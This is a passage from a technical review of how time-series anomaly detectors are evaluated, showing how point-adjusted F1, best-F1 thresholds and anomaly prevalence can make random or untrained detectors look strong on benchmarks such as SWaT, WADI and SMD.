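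A smooth, accurate score gains little from point adjustment by comparison. Suppose a test set of 100,000 points has five anomaly segments of 1,000 points each. One detector flags four of the segments from start to finish but keeps flagging for 200 points after each one ends, as can happen with overlapping windows. It has 4,000 true positives, 800 false positives and 1,000 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.82. Point adjustment doesn't change this score, because the detector already flagged every point in the segments it found. The random detector from the earlier example flags about 25 anomalous points and 475 normal ones. Its point-wise F1 is 0.009, but its PA-F1 is 0.95, well above the accurate detector's 0.82.

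The same bias can distort comparisons between detectors that perform better than chance. Sørbø and Ruocco note that some methods produce short peaks and others wide stretches of high scores, whatever the threshold. Two methods that find the same events can get very different adjusted scores, because the one with wider stretches produces more false positives around the edges of an event and gets no extra credit for flagging more points inside it.

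Trained detectors can also flag only a small part of each anomalous segment, and point adjustment hides this. Alves and colleagues trained OmniAnomaly 100 times on each SMD machine and found that it flagged only about 21% of each segment's length on average. The flags were often scattered, and on one machine seven detected segments contained around 68 separate runs of flags. For these results, OmniAnomaly set its threshold from its training scores. When Alves and colleagues instead used the test labels to find the threshold with the highest PA-F1, the average PA-F1 rose from 0.746 to 0.933, while the flagged share of each segment fell to about 16%. The number of separate alarms per machine fell from 147 to 62. On the machine with the 68 runs, the detector now flagged points in five of eight segments and covered 0.4% of the average segment's length, with a precision of 1.

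A detector that raises one alarm per incident and is never wrong would be excellent for an operator. But PA-F1 can be almost as high when most of a detector's sparse flags are wrong.

### What the operator wants

Supporters of point adjustment fairly object that point-wise F1 undervalues detectors that catch an incident but flag few of its points. A detector that raises a single correct alarm at the start of a 1,000-point incident, with no false alarms, has a point-wise recall of 0.001, even though that alarm tells the operator everything necessary. Garg and colleagues agree that operators care more about events than time points, and describe an ideal detector as one that flags at least one point in each event and has no false positives. *TimeSeriesBench* similarly defends point adjustment as a better match for real-time monitoring in industry.

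Another reason not to require a detector to flag every point is that people often label a whole period as anomalous even if the abnormal behaviour comes and goes. Kim and colleagues found that some stretches of SWaT labelled as anomalous looked more like normal data than like other anomalies. A score that penalises a detector for not flagging these stretches can underestimate its ability.

But an alert is useful only if it leads the operator to the problem in time. Drawing on earlier work, Sørbø and Ruocco object that the operator may look at the data and see nothing wrong if the anomaly is subtle and lasts much longer than the alert. A late alert may also be useless, so *Beyond Sharing*, which uses the operator argument to justify point adjustment, also reports a version in which the detector must flag the anomaly within k points of its start. *TimeSeriesBench* proposes a similar limit.

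A limit on delay makes it much harder for random scores to get a high PA-F1, because a segment now counts as detected only if one of its first k points is flagged. Recall becomes 1 − δ^k, and the formula for precision stays the same. With k = 10 and 5% prevalence, a 1,000-point segment is as hard to detect as a ten-point segment was without the limit, and the best PA-F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.37. This is still well above the F1 of random scores without adjustment, because flagging one of the first k points counts as detecting the whole segment.

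The operator argument justifies the adjusted recall but not the adjusted precision. If one alert is enough to detect an incident, a recall of 1 is reasonable when every incident has an alert. By the same reasoning, precision should be the share of alerts that are correct. Sørbø and Ruocco give an example with one long anomaly and two short alerts, only one of which falls inside it. Precision should therefore be 0.5, but adjustment raises it to nearly 1. In a similar example of theirs, the point-wise F1 is 0.17 and the PA-F1 is 0.95.

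The error arises because a correct alert counts for every point in the incident, including those the detector never flagged, while a false alert counts only for the points it covers. In the test set of 100,000 points, the random detector raises about 500 alerts, of which 25 are correct. With one reading a minute, that is about seven alerts a day for ten weeks. An operator would find 95% of them false, but PA-F1 is based on a precision of 0.913 for this detector.

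Measuring precision before the adjustment removes most of the problem. The random detector's recall stays at 0.993, but its precision drops to 0.05 and its F1 to 0.095, the same as for a detector that flags everything. Garg and colleagues' composite F1 combines precision and recall in this way. PA%K, from Kim and colleagues, keeps the adjustment but applies it to a segment only if the detector has flagged a minimum share of its points.

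Another option is to count both true positives and false positives by event instead of by point. *TimeSeriesBench* describes a detector that finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms, yet has an adjusted precision of 0.8. Its event-wise version of point adjustment counts each anomalous segment once, whatever its length. If every false flag also counts as one alarm, the random detector's F1 falls to about 0.02. The drawback is that an incident lasting all day then counts the same as one lasting a minute.

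## Did high point-adjusted scores reflect better detectors?

Random noise can reach a high PA-F1, but a published detector with a high PA-F1 may still detect anomalies well. Researchers have checked this by rescoring published detectors without the adjustment and comparing them with methods too simple to have learned anything. The results vary between detectors. Anomaly Transformer has a PA-F1 above 0.9 on SWaT, yet in one reproduction its alarms were no better than chance. Several older networks do find real anomalies, but only about as well as an untrained network.

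### Networks that nobody trained

Kim and colleagues built two baselines that learn nothing from the data. One is a small recurrent autoencoder that keeps its random initial weights. These weights are close to zero, so the output ŵ is too, and the reconstruction error ‖w − ŵ‖² is roughly ‖w‖², the squared size of the input. The other uses the input's size as the anomaly score, with no network. Both scores rise when a sensor reading suddenly jumps, as happens in many of these benchmarks' anomalies.

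On point-wise F1, the baselines did about as well as most trained detectors:

| Benchmark | Input size | Untrained network | Best of seven trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.81 (GDN) |
| WADI | 0.353 | 0.331 | 0.57 (GDN) |
| MSL | 0.239 | 0.236 | 0.217 (GDN) |
| SMAP | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.333 (DAGMM) |
| SMD | 0.494 | 0.466 | 0.529 (GDN) |

OmniAnomaly's score on SWaT, 0.782, falls between the two baselines. Across seven detectors and five benchmarks, the trained detector beat both baselines in nine of 35 comparisons. Five of those nine wins were on SMAP, where flagging everything scores 0.227 and four of the five winning detectors scored 0.252 or less. GDN, which forecasts sensor readings using learned dependencies between sensors, has the best record. Kim and colleagues write that it beat the baselines on every dataset, but it scored slightly below both in their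 MSL results.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Many of the trained detectors' scores on SWaT and WADI come from the original papers, which may have prepared the data differently. The baseline scores they are compared with also depend on the window length, which Kim and colleagues fixed at 120. On SWaT, WADI and SMAP, the F1 for input size mostly rose with longer windows after an initial dip, because a long window is more likely to contain a spike.

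Both baselines have some skill, since a point-wise F1 near 0.78 on SWaT is well above the 0.216 that random scores get. That skill may be limited, though, because a detector that found only the longest SWaT attack would get about 0.79. Event counts in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sehili and Zhang, 2023) are consistent with this. At the best-F1 threshold, GDN had a point-wise F1 of 0.821 on SWaT but found only 11 of the 35 attacks, while a PCA baseline had 0.810 and found 15.

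### The same detectors under different metrics

Removing the adjustment can turn a ranking upside down. The SWaT comparison of Anomaly Transformer and PCA by Sarfraz and colleagues also included random predictions:

| | PA-F1 | Point-wise F1 | Range-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |

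By PA-F1, random predictions come first and PCA last. Both of the other metrics give exactly the opposite order.

The score in the random row depends on how often the random detector raises a flag. Flagging time points by tossing a fair coin would give a PA-F1 of only about 0.36 on SWaT, because it would catch practically every attack but also flag half of all normal points. To reach 0.963, a random detector has to flag no more than about 1% of normal points. The 0.963 is therefore the score of noise at a favourable threshold, much like the 0.969 that Kim and colleagues measured. It is still a fair comparison for networks whose thresholds were also chosen on the test labels, but it doesn't mean that any random output would beat them.

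Kim and colleagues also checked whether PA-F1 and point-wise F1 rank detectors similarly. Kendall's rank correlation between the two metrics was 0.07 on SWaT and 0.43 on WADI, where 1 means they order every pair of detectors the same way and −1 means they disagree on every pair. The comparison covered five published detectors, the two untrained baselines and random scores. The random scores lower the correlation sharply because they have the highest PA-F1 and the lowest point-wise F1 on both datasets.

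For the five published detectors alone, the same results give a correlation of 0.4 on SWaT and 0.8 on WADI. Five detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, and unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.8, in either direction, about one time in twelve. Still, the low published figures are mainly evidence that PA-F1 fails to distinguish noise from real detectors, and only weak evidence that it misranks ordinary detectors.

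In another experiment, Sarfraz and colleagues tested what the networks had learned. They trained linear models to reproduce the outputs of finished deep detectors, then used these copies to detect anomalies. The copies performed about as well as the originals. For TranAD, an attention-based network, the two F1 scores were 0.799 and 0.800, both well above chance. A linear model can only add up weighted readings, so whatever else TranAD could compute made no visible difference to its score. TranAD does have skill, but its extra complexity was unnecessary on the data used to justify it. A harder dataset might give a different result.

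### Anomaly Transformer and DCdetector

Anomaly Transformer is based on the idea that an abnormal time point has little in common with the rest of the series. The network's attention weights measure how strongly each point relates to the others, so an abnormal point's weights should concentrate on its immediate neighbours. The original paper evaluated the detector only with point adjustment.

Sehili and Zhang ran the official code and reproduced the high adjusted scores. They then computed the point-wise F1 at the best threshold for Anomaly Transformer and three other detectors, including NCAD, a convolutional network whose original paper also used only point adjustment. The top row below follows from the prevalence of anomalies in their data and is not from their paper.

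| | SWaT | WADI | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.214 | 0.108 | 0.435 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.214 | 0.108 | 0.434 |
| NCAD | 0.217 | 0.114 | 0.429 |
| GDN | 0.821 | 0.567 | 0.594 |
| PCA | 0.810 | 0.374 | 0.538 |

Anomaly Transformer matches the trivial detector to within 0.001 on all three datasets. No threshold on its scores gave a better point-wise F1 than flagging practically the whole series.

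At the threshold with the highest PA-F1, it behaved very differently on SWaT. It flagged 4,097 points, fewer than 1% of the total, and reached a PA-F1 of 0.97. Only 473 of those points (11.5%) lay inside an attack. Attacks make up 12.0% of the test set, so the same number of flags placed at random would have hit about 491 attack points. The flags were almost evenly spaced, about one every 110 seconds for five days. Even spacing works better than random spacing under point adjustment because any attack much longer than the usual gap will contain a flag.

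The way Anomaly Transformer weights errors may explain this rhythm. It processes the series in windows of 100 points and multiplies each point's reconstruction error by a weight that depends on how the point compares with the rest of its window. The weights in a window add up to one, so some point tends to stand out in every window, even when nothing is wrong. Sehili and Zhang also got essentially the same adjusted scores from untrained versions of Anomaly Transformer and NCAD as from trained ones, so the scores evidently didn't depend on training.

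Sarfraz and colleagues report a point-wise F1 of 0.765 for Anomaly Transformer on SWaT, but Sehili and Zhang report 0.214. Differences in data preparation alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two studies may also have converted the network's output into a score differently. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, changing that step moved one autoencoder's composite F-score from about 0.1 to 0.6. If the higher figure comes mostly from reconstruction error, it would resemble the scores of Kim and colleagues' untrained baselines. PCA had a higher point-wise F1 than Anomaly Transformer in both studies, so its advantage does not depend on which figure is right.

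DCdetector, which contrasts two attention-based views of the same data, shows a similar pattern on one dataset. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Golchin, Rekabdar and Justo, 2026) lists its precision on SMD as 0.043, its recall as 0.997 and its F1 as 0.083. Since 4.16% of the points are anomalous, these scores imply that it flagged about 96% of all points. Flagging every point would have given an F1 of 0.080.

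On a collection of website traffic series from Yahoo, the same paper reports an F1 of 0.112 for DCdetector. That is far below the best earlier method's 0.723, but about three times what flagging every point would achieve. The detector found 94% of the anomalous points by flagging roughly 28% of the series, so its scores contained some information. Golchin and colleagues don't state whether they adjusted the scores, but such low values suggest they didn't. They also may not have run every baseline themselves, since their SMD score for the detector THOC, 0.1679, matches the 0.168 that Kim and colleagues had published four years earlier. The DCdetector result is therefore a warning sign, but weaker evidence than the Anomaly Transformer reproduction, where the individual flags are known.

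### Did the metric push designs towards noise?

Anomaly Transformer's training adjusts its weights to reconstruct the input and to separate normal from abnormal attention patterns, and neither aim involves PA-F1. Sarfraz and colleagues' suggestion that models "implicitly optimize for near random predictions" under point adjustment therefore can't be literally true of training. If the metric had an influence, it came through the threshold, the choice of design or the selection of papers for publication.

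The effect on the threshold is the easiest to demonstrate. When Sehili and Zhang switched the same network from the best threshold for point-wise scoring to the best one for point-adjusted scoring, it went from flagging practically everything to flagging under 1% of points. OmniAnomaly also flagged less of each anomaly when Alves and colleagues tuned its threshold for PA-F1. But changing the threshold doesn't change the detector's anomaly scores, so if those scores rank time points well, a researcher can always move the threshold back.

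Evidence about design is more circumstantial. Anomaly Transformer and NCAD, the two networks whose original papers relied on point adjustment alone, did no better than chance without it. GDN, whose original paper used point-wise F1, held up well. One would expect this pattern if researchers keep the designs that do well on their chosen metric, but there are only three networks here, and they differ in much more than the metric their papers used.

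Other detectors don't fit the pattern. The papers on USAD and OmniAnomaly also used point adjustment, yet both detectors have a point-wise F1 of about 0.78 to 0.79 on SWaT, much closer to the untrained baselines than to noise. The figures from Sarfraz and colleagues also partly conflict with their own suggestion. Anomaly Transformer's point-wise F1 of 0.765 is far above the 0.218 of random predictions. Of the two metrics without point adjustment, only the range-wise F1 puts it closer to noise than to PCA.

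Noisy designs can also get published because a metric fails to screen them out, even if nobody moved step by step towards noise. Suppose a researcher comes up with an architecture that happens to produce regular spikes. The researcher would drop it after seeing its poor point-wise F1, but publishes it because its PA-F1 is excellent. The similar scores of the untrained networks fit this account well, since the spikes seem to come with the architecture. To show a gradual drift, researchers would need development records listing every version they tried, with its adjusted and unadjusted scores. Without such records, the evidence much better supports the claim that PA-F1 fails to screen out near-random designs than the claim that tuning to PA-F1 produces them.

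Reporting practices can add to the problem after the design is finished. Sehili and Zhang describe a paper that scored its own detector with point adjustment but compared it with at least one point-wise result, for GDN. In Kim and colleagues' results, GDN has a point-wise F1 of 0.57 and a PA-F1 of 0.855 on WADI, so such a mixed comparison could create a gap of almost 0.29 between two identical detectors. Sehili and Zhang also say that the TranAD paper used point adjustment without mentioning it in the text. They assume that such practices are unintentional, but the practices would still mislead readers and reviewers.

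### Are the datasets to blame?

A year before Kim and colleagues posted their critique, Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, had blamed the data for what they considered largely illusory progress. They identified four flaws in popular benchmarks, including the Numenta collection, the two spacecraft datasets and SMD:

- *Triviality.* Many anomalies are so obvious that one line of code finds them. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo benchmark this way, typically by flagging unusually large jumps between neighbouring points.
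- *Unrealistic density.* In some spacecraft series, a single anomaly takes up more than half of the test data.
- *Wrong labels.* New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, among them Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only those would be marked as a complete failure.
- *Run-to-failure bias.* Recordings often stop when a system breaks, so anomalies cluster near the end. A detector that always flags the last point has a good chance of being right.

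Wu and Keogh chose the constants in their Yahoo one-liners separately for each series, searching for values that solved it. Their result is therefore an upper limit, like a score at the best-F1 threshold, and an operator without labels could not reproduce it. They reply that deep detectors have ten or more parameters of their own. Their argument also holds if the one-liners are impractical to deploy, because if a simple expression can separate the anomalies at all, success on the benchmark is poor evidence that a task requires a deep network.

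Bad data and point adjustment explain different observations. Trivial anomalies can explain why untrained networks and PCA get strong point-wise scores, which don't involve point adjustment, because obvious anomalies are easy for any detector to find. But triviality can't explain how Anomaly Transformer reached a PA-F1 of 0.97 with alarms that hit attacks at the chance rate. Explaining that score requires point adjustment. The two problems also reinforce each other, since long anomalies are what lets random alarms score so highly under point adjustment.

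Wu and Keogh responded by building the UCR anomaly archive. Each series has exactly one anomaly, and the detector outputs its most likely location. The answer is right or wrong, with some tolerance at the edges, so there is no threshold to tune. The anomaly is usually a tiny part of the series, so a random guess rarely succeeds.

To get trustworthy labels, the archive's makers sometimes relied on evidence outside the series. They confirmed one irregularity in a patient's pulse with a heart recording made at the same time. In other cases they inserted a plausible anomaly. For example, they put one step by a limping person's weak left foot into a recording of the right foot. They also asked hundreds of research groups for data and received nothing, so the archive largely reflects their own judgement.

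Sehili and Zhang disagree that anomalies must be so sparse. They argue that a test set needs many anomalies of different kinds to measure how well a detector generalises. The high density in SWaT and WADI comes from deliberate attacks on working equipment, and the training data contain no attacks. They think density becomes a concern mainly when researchers can train on an unrealistic number of labelled anomalies.

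Many deep detectors, including GDN, are designed to notice when sensors that usually move together stop doing so. In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight popular benchmarks contain anomalies that require this ability. For each anomaly segment, they checked whether any single sensor strayed more than three standard deviations from its average over the preceding 300 normal points, and whether correlations between sensors had changed. Among 373 segments of at least ten points, none showed a change in correlations alone.

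The single-sensor test is easy to pass by chance. A typical SMD segment has 3,420 readings (90 time points from 38 sensors), and about nine of them would be more than three standard deviations from the mean if the readings were normally distributed. Pinet and colleagues therefore also measured how long the deviations lasted. On six of the eight benchmarks, at least half of the segments had a deviating sensor for 89% to 100% of their length. Chance can't explain that, although slow drift in normal behaviour might contribute. The other two benchmarks, MSL and SMAP, consist mostly of on-off signals, for which the test is poorly suited.

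If most anomalies in the benchmarks show up in single sensors, a network that models relationships between sensors has little advantage, and its failure to beat PCA is partly due to the benchmarks. Pinet and colleagues created artificial data in which each sensor looked normal by itself and only the relationships between sensors broke. As expected, detectors that treated every sensor separately did little better than chance. The task should have favoured CATCH, a recent network designed to model relationships between sensors. But in the easier of two versions, CATCH had an average PR-AUC of 0.37, compared with 0.89 for a simple linear autoencoder that took all sensors together as input. These averages cover many settings, including poor ones, and the data are far simpler than data from a real plant.

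### Evidence in favour of the adjusted score

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* reports a statistically significant correlation between adjusted F1 and VUS-ROC, which counts in favour of point adjustment. If adjusted F1 were pure noise, it would not correlate with a metric that involves no point adjustment. The study is also much larger than the comparisons above, with five kinds of detector in several configurations, more than 275 series and over 5,000 trained models.

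But with so many models, even a modest correlation would be statistically significant, and a correlation across a whole pool doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is good, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation demonstrated. The pool also drew on five popular, established detectors and included no random scores. PA-F1 can rank such detectors reasonably well and still put a spiky, near-random one above them all. Similarly, in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the two metrics agreed moderately to strongly on five published detectors until the ranking included noise. A high PA-F1 is therefore more informative about a detector already known to produce sensible scores than about a new design, but researchers have most often relied on it for new designs.

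### Deep detectors on newer benchmarks

Better data and metrics have not restored the large lead that deep detectors once seemed to have. In the TSB-AD benchmark, which covers 40 curated datasets, Liu and Paparrizos found that statistical methods and lightweight models often outperform the latest deep ones. Neural networks did show promise on data from several sensors, as did foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series, on anomalies that last a single time point.

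*RandomAD* (Xi and Lin, 2025) treats C22MP, which uses no deep network, as the state of the art for single-sensor data. C22MP combines a small set of hand-crafted features with Matrix Profile, a technique that looks for stretches of a series unlike any other stretch.

Pinet and colleagues report VUS-PR scores for CrossAD, one of the strongest recent deep detectors. VUS-PR is a version of PR-AUC that tolerates small timing errors, and a no-skill detector would score roughly the prevalence of anomalies. CrossAD scored 0.23 on SMD and 0.39 on SWaT, both well above prevalence but with plenty of room for improvement. On SMAP, it scored 0.14 at a prevalence of 0.13, barely better than chance.

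Golchin and colleagues' SMD results look similar. Their best new detector, which uses a language model and some labelled anomalies during training, had an F1 of 0.530. The best earlier method, CARLA, had 0.511, and TranAD had 0.361. Kim and colleagues got 0.494 on the same benchmark from the size of the input alone. The two papers may have chosen thresholds differently, so small differences mean little, but a detector trained with labels in 2026 should be much further ahead of a baseline that learns nothing.

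## What changes when detectors are tuned or ranked by another metric?

Switching to another metric often changes which detector looks best, but the performance lost by choosing with the wrong metric varies widely. The loss was large in the SWaT comparison of Anomaly Transformer and PCA, where the detector with the higher PA-F1 had a much lower range-wise F1. In the same study, using F1 instead of PR-AUC to decide how to scale a detector's errors made little difference.

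### Tuning for attacks instead of time points

Fung, Srinarasi and colleagues (2022), in *ICS Anomaly Detection Test Suite*, ran the most direct test on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. They trained autoencoders and similar networks on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, a third water dataset. Each trained detector also needs a window length and a threshold, which is a percentile of its errors on validation data. One example grid has three percentiles and four window lengths, giving 12 combinations. For each metric, the software finds the combination that scores best, then scores that combination on all the other metrics. The researchers set aside 30% of each test recording for tuning, taking it from the start of SWaT and WADI but from the end of BATADAL, whose first 30% contains no attacks.

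Range-based metrics, which compare whole stretches of flagged and labelled time, led to different conclusions from point-wise F1 about which detection strategies were best. To see how this can happen, suppose a recording has one attack of 5,000 seconds and nine attacks of 100 seconds. One setting flags 90% of the long attack and misses the rest, while another flags half of every attack. Both also wrongly flag 100 normal seconds. The first setting has the higher point-wise F1, 0.86 compared with 0.66, but it detects only one of the ten attacks, while the second detects all ten.

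This evidence shows that the choice of detector depends on the metric, but not that point-wise F1 selects bad detectors. Range-based metrics can put more weight on avoiding false alarms or detecting attacks early, and operators with different priorities should choose different detectors.

Fung and colleagues also found that performance depended little on the network's architecture or hyperparameters, and that published networks were often larger than necessary. In the forty-detector example, this would mean that the candidates differ little in real quality G, so most of the winner's lead will be noise, whichever metric picks it. Other training choices mattered more. In one convolutional network, the validation error stopped improving after the sixth pass through the data, and without early stopping the network overfit. Early stopping, shuffling the normal data, correcting the attack labels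 and removing unstable sensors made results better and more reproducible. No earlier study had used all four practices, so differences between published scores may partly reflect these choices.

### Which detector comes first?

Sarfraz and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between finished detectors. They scored 15 detectors, not counting random predictions, on SWaT, SMD and two versions of WADI, using PA-F1, point-wise F1 and range-wise F1. The table shows which detector a researcher would pick by PA-F1 and by point-wise F1, along with that detector's range-wise F1.

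| Benchmark | Best by PA-F1 | Its range-wise F1 | Best by point-wise F1 | Its range-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Anomaly Transformer | 0.331 | PCA | 0.574 |
| WADI, 127 sensors | GDN | 0.434 | PCA | 0.557 |
| WADI, 112 sensors | GDN | 0.588 | PCA | 0.699 |
| SMD | GDN | 0.570 | PCA | 0.580 |

Selecting by PA-F1 gives a worse detector each time, though the loss on SMD is negligible. PCA also has the highest range-wise F1 on all four benchmarks, so switching between the two unadjusted metrics changes only the ranking below first place. On SWaT, for example, GDN drops from third by point-wise F1 to ninth by range-wise F1, while a single-layer linear network rises from eleventh to fifth.

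This comes close to the experiment needed to show that tuning on a metric selects worse detectors, because range-wise F1 was not used to make either choice. But it uses the same test data to choose detectors and to judge them, and it gives each detector its best threshold for each metric. PCA is also the baseline that Sarfraz and colleagues proposed, in a paper arguing that simple methods are enough.

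Lyu compared more metrics on the 250 series of the UCR archive and found a mean rank correlation of 0.68, but none of the six detectors was deep. If there are no ties, this correlation means that two metrics put about 84% of detector pairs in the same order, or between 12 and 13 of the 15 pairs. The average correlation was below 0.6 on 24% of the series. Most of the disagreement was between metrics based on ROC curves and those based on precision and recall. The mean correlation was higher, at 0.78, among the metrics Lyu recommends.

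The metrics agreed much less on which detector was best. The top detector differed on 63% of series even among the recommended metrics, and on 84% among all the replacements for point adjustment. These percentages probably overstate the problem. They appear to count a series if even one metric gives a different top detector from the rest, so adding metrics raises them even if each pair agrees fairly well. They also don't account for how close the top detectors were, and swapping two nearly tied detectors makes almost no difference to performance.

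Whichever metric researchers use, the detector that scores best on clean data may not work best in an industrial plant, where sensors can fail. Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026) argue that point-level results on curated datasets have limited value for choosing a model in practice. They tested 14 models on five datasets, scoring them by event while simulating sensor dropouts, gradual drift, noise and shifted windows.

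### Scaling errors and leaving out sensors

In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the scoring function, which combines the errors from different sensors, often mattered more than the model. Scoring functions that adapted to changes during the test period did better overall than fixed ones, and with one of these adaptive functions, a simple model beat more elaborate networks.

Sarfraz and colleagues isolated one part of this step by changing only how they scaled the errors. Their point-wise F1 scores on SWaT were:

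| | No scaling | Mean and standard deviation | Median and interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.767 | 0.685 | 0.810 |
| TranAD | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Simple graph and recurrent network | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| PCA | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.756 |

PCA ranks first and GDN last when scaling uses the mean and standard deviation, but with the median and interquartile range, GDN ranks second and PCA last. A paper that used one scaling rule throughout could therefore support either method, depending on the rule, without changing the detectors.

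For their main results, Sarfraz and colleagues scaled the data in whichever way scored best for each detector. This treats the detectors equally, but it is still selection on the test data, and it raises GDN's score by 0.125 compared with the worst scaling. Their conclusion that PCA is better than GDN and TranAD mostly holds when all three use the same scaling. PCA then leads in five of the six comparisons across SWaT and the smaller version of WADI. The exception is scaling by the median and interquartile range on SWaT.

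In the same experiment, which covered four detectors on two datasets, the scaling option with the best point-wise F1 also had the best PR-AUC in six of eight cases. In the other two, choosing by F1 instead of PR-AUC lowered PR-AUC by only 0.021 and 0.025. Searching for a good scaling rule changed the scores much more than switching between these two metrics did.

The choice of sensors can matter even more. On WADI, Sarfraz and colleagues tested a simple rule that flags any reading outside the range seen in training. Its point-wise F1 was 0.101 with 127 sensors and 0.465 with 112. The first score is no better than random predictions, while the second is close to the 0.511 that TranAD scored on the same 112 sensors. The rule probably did worse with 127 sensors because a few of them drifted out of their training range during normal operation, which triggered false alarms almost constantly.

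Anomaly prevalence probably does not explain the gain, because the listed prevalence is lower in the smaller version, which should reduce F1. The results also cast doubt on the listed figures. Random predictions scored 0.101 on both versions, which is the F1 from flagging everything when prevalence is 5.3%. At the 9.5% listed for the larger version, the score would have been about 0.17. The evaluation may therefore have used the lower prevalence for both.

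Removing sensors can be legitimate. Fung and colleagues provide a tool that compares each sensor's distribution in the training and test recordings and removes the sensors that differ too much. It removed 11 sensors from SWaT and 10 from WADI, but improved detection only on SWaT. The tool needs no labels for individual attacks, but it uses the test recording, which an operator choosing sensors before the system goes live would not have. It could also remove a sensor that differs because it recorded an attack.

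### What the best threshold hides

Some researchers use a best-F1 threshold because they have too few labels to do anything else. *Two-Stage Deep Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2022) uses factory data with so few recorded alarms that a threshold could hardly be tuned beforehand. It searches exhaustively for two thresholds at once and presents the result as the best performance the detector could achieve.

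A best-F1 score does not show whether a detector's anomaly scores keep the same scale over time. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that only 1% of normal points exceed. A year later the equipment has aged, and 20% of normal points exceed it. Even if the detector still flags every anomaly, at 5% prevalence its precision is 0.21 and its F1 is 0.34. If the anomalies' scores have risen as well, the best F1 could still be near 1, because the search would choose a higher threshold.

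Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomaMind*, report results that show how large the gap can be. They compare detectors on four collections of web traffic and service data, giving both the F1 of each detector's final predictions and its best F1. These are the averages for the six deep detectors in their comparison:

| Dataset | F1 of final predictions | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.38 | 0.54 |
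| KPI | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| WSD | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| IOPS | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Across all four datasets, F1 averages 0.44 at the best threshold but 0.29 for the final predictions, about a third lower. Part of the gap comes from how the detectors set their thresholds, and a better rule for setting them might narrow it. The best F1 is also especially inflated if the search picks a new threshold for every series, as the averaging over series suggests.

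Detectors lose different amounts of F1 when they are scored on their final predictions instead of at the best-F1 threshold, so the two scores can rank them differently. On three of the datasets the rankings are similar, with Kendall correlations between 0.73 and 0.87 for the six deep detectors, but on IOPS the correlation is −0.47. There, NCAD has the lowest best F1 of the six (0.299) but the highest F1 for its final predictions (0.281). M2N2, a detector that adapts to new data as it runs, has the highest best F1 (0.496) but ranks fourth on its final predictions (0.178). NCAD was trained on labelled anomalies in this comparison, which may have helped it separate normal from abnormal scores at a usable threshold.

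Best F1 also biases comparisons between different kinds of detector. ARGOS, which uses language models to write detection rules, labels each point as anomalous or not. It has no threshold to adjust, so its best F1 and actual F1 on IOPS are both 0.301. TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting network, has a best F1 of 0.435 but an actual F1 of 0.147. A researcher ranking by best F1 would therefore choose TimesFM, although ARGOS made much better predictions.

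Several approaches can avoid or limit this problem, but each has drawbacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) chooses a threshold that gives a high F1 on labelled validation data, then keeps it fixed for the test. With its threshold fixed, the SOD method found 92% of attack points, but its precision was only 0.11. Retuning the threshold on the test labels could have hidden part of that failure. However, choosing the threshold on validation data requires labelled attacks before the final test.

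Setting the threshold on normal data alone avoids that requirement, but all of that data must actually be normal. In *Definitional Label Leakage in Aquaculture Water Quality*, a study of monitoring at fish farms, a rule about how long an event had to last caused some abnormal readings to be labelled normal. These readings raised the percentile threshold, and the reconstruction-based detectors' performance collapsed.

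Reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, makes it easier to compare detectors at a false alarm rate an operator might accept. But *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) notes that it takes this recall value from the test data's ROC curve. The result therefore still depends on the test labels and doesn't show that anyone could have found the right threshold in advance.

### The same detector on another test set

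F1 can also rise when nothing about the detector or its threshold changes. If t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and π the prevalence, then

F1 = 2πt / (πt + (1 − π)f + π)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of anomalous points and 5% of normal ones. If 5% of points are anomalous, its precision is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0475), or 0.46, and its F1 is 0.58. At 20% prevalence, precision rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 0.80, and F1 is also 0.80. At 1% prevalence, F1 is 0.24. The detector's error rates on anomalous and normal points are the same in all three cases, so F1 changes only because the share of anomalies does.

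Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, used this effect to raise a single method's scores step by step. They worked with tables instead of time series, using medical data on heart rhythm and thyroid disease, and records of computer network traffic. Their detector was a one-class support vector machine with default settings, which learns a boundary around normal examples. They averaged the results of each experiment over 100 runs.

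The experiment began with a conventional split, which held back 20% of the data for testing and used the training labels to set the threshold. The second step moved the anomalies from the training data into the test set. This can seem sensible because the detector trains only on normal examples, so anomalies left in the training data would be wasted. The third step cut the share of normal examples held back for testing from 20% to 5%, and the last switched to the best-F1 threshold.

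| Test set and threshold | Heart rhythm | Network traffic | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all data, threshold from training labels | 0.451 | 0.102 | 0.446 |
| 20% of normal data and all anomalies, threshold from test prevalence | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.647 |
| 5% of normal data and all anomalies, threshold from test prevalence | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.781 |
| Same test set, best-F1 threshold | 0.888 | 0.971 | 0.803 |

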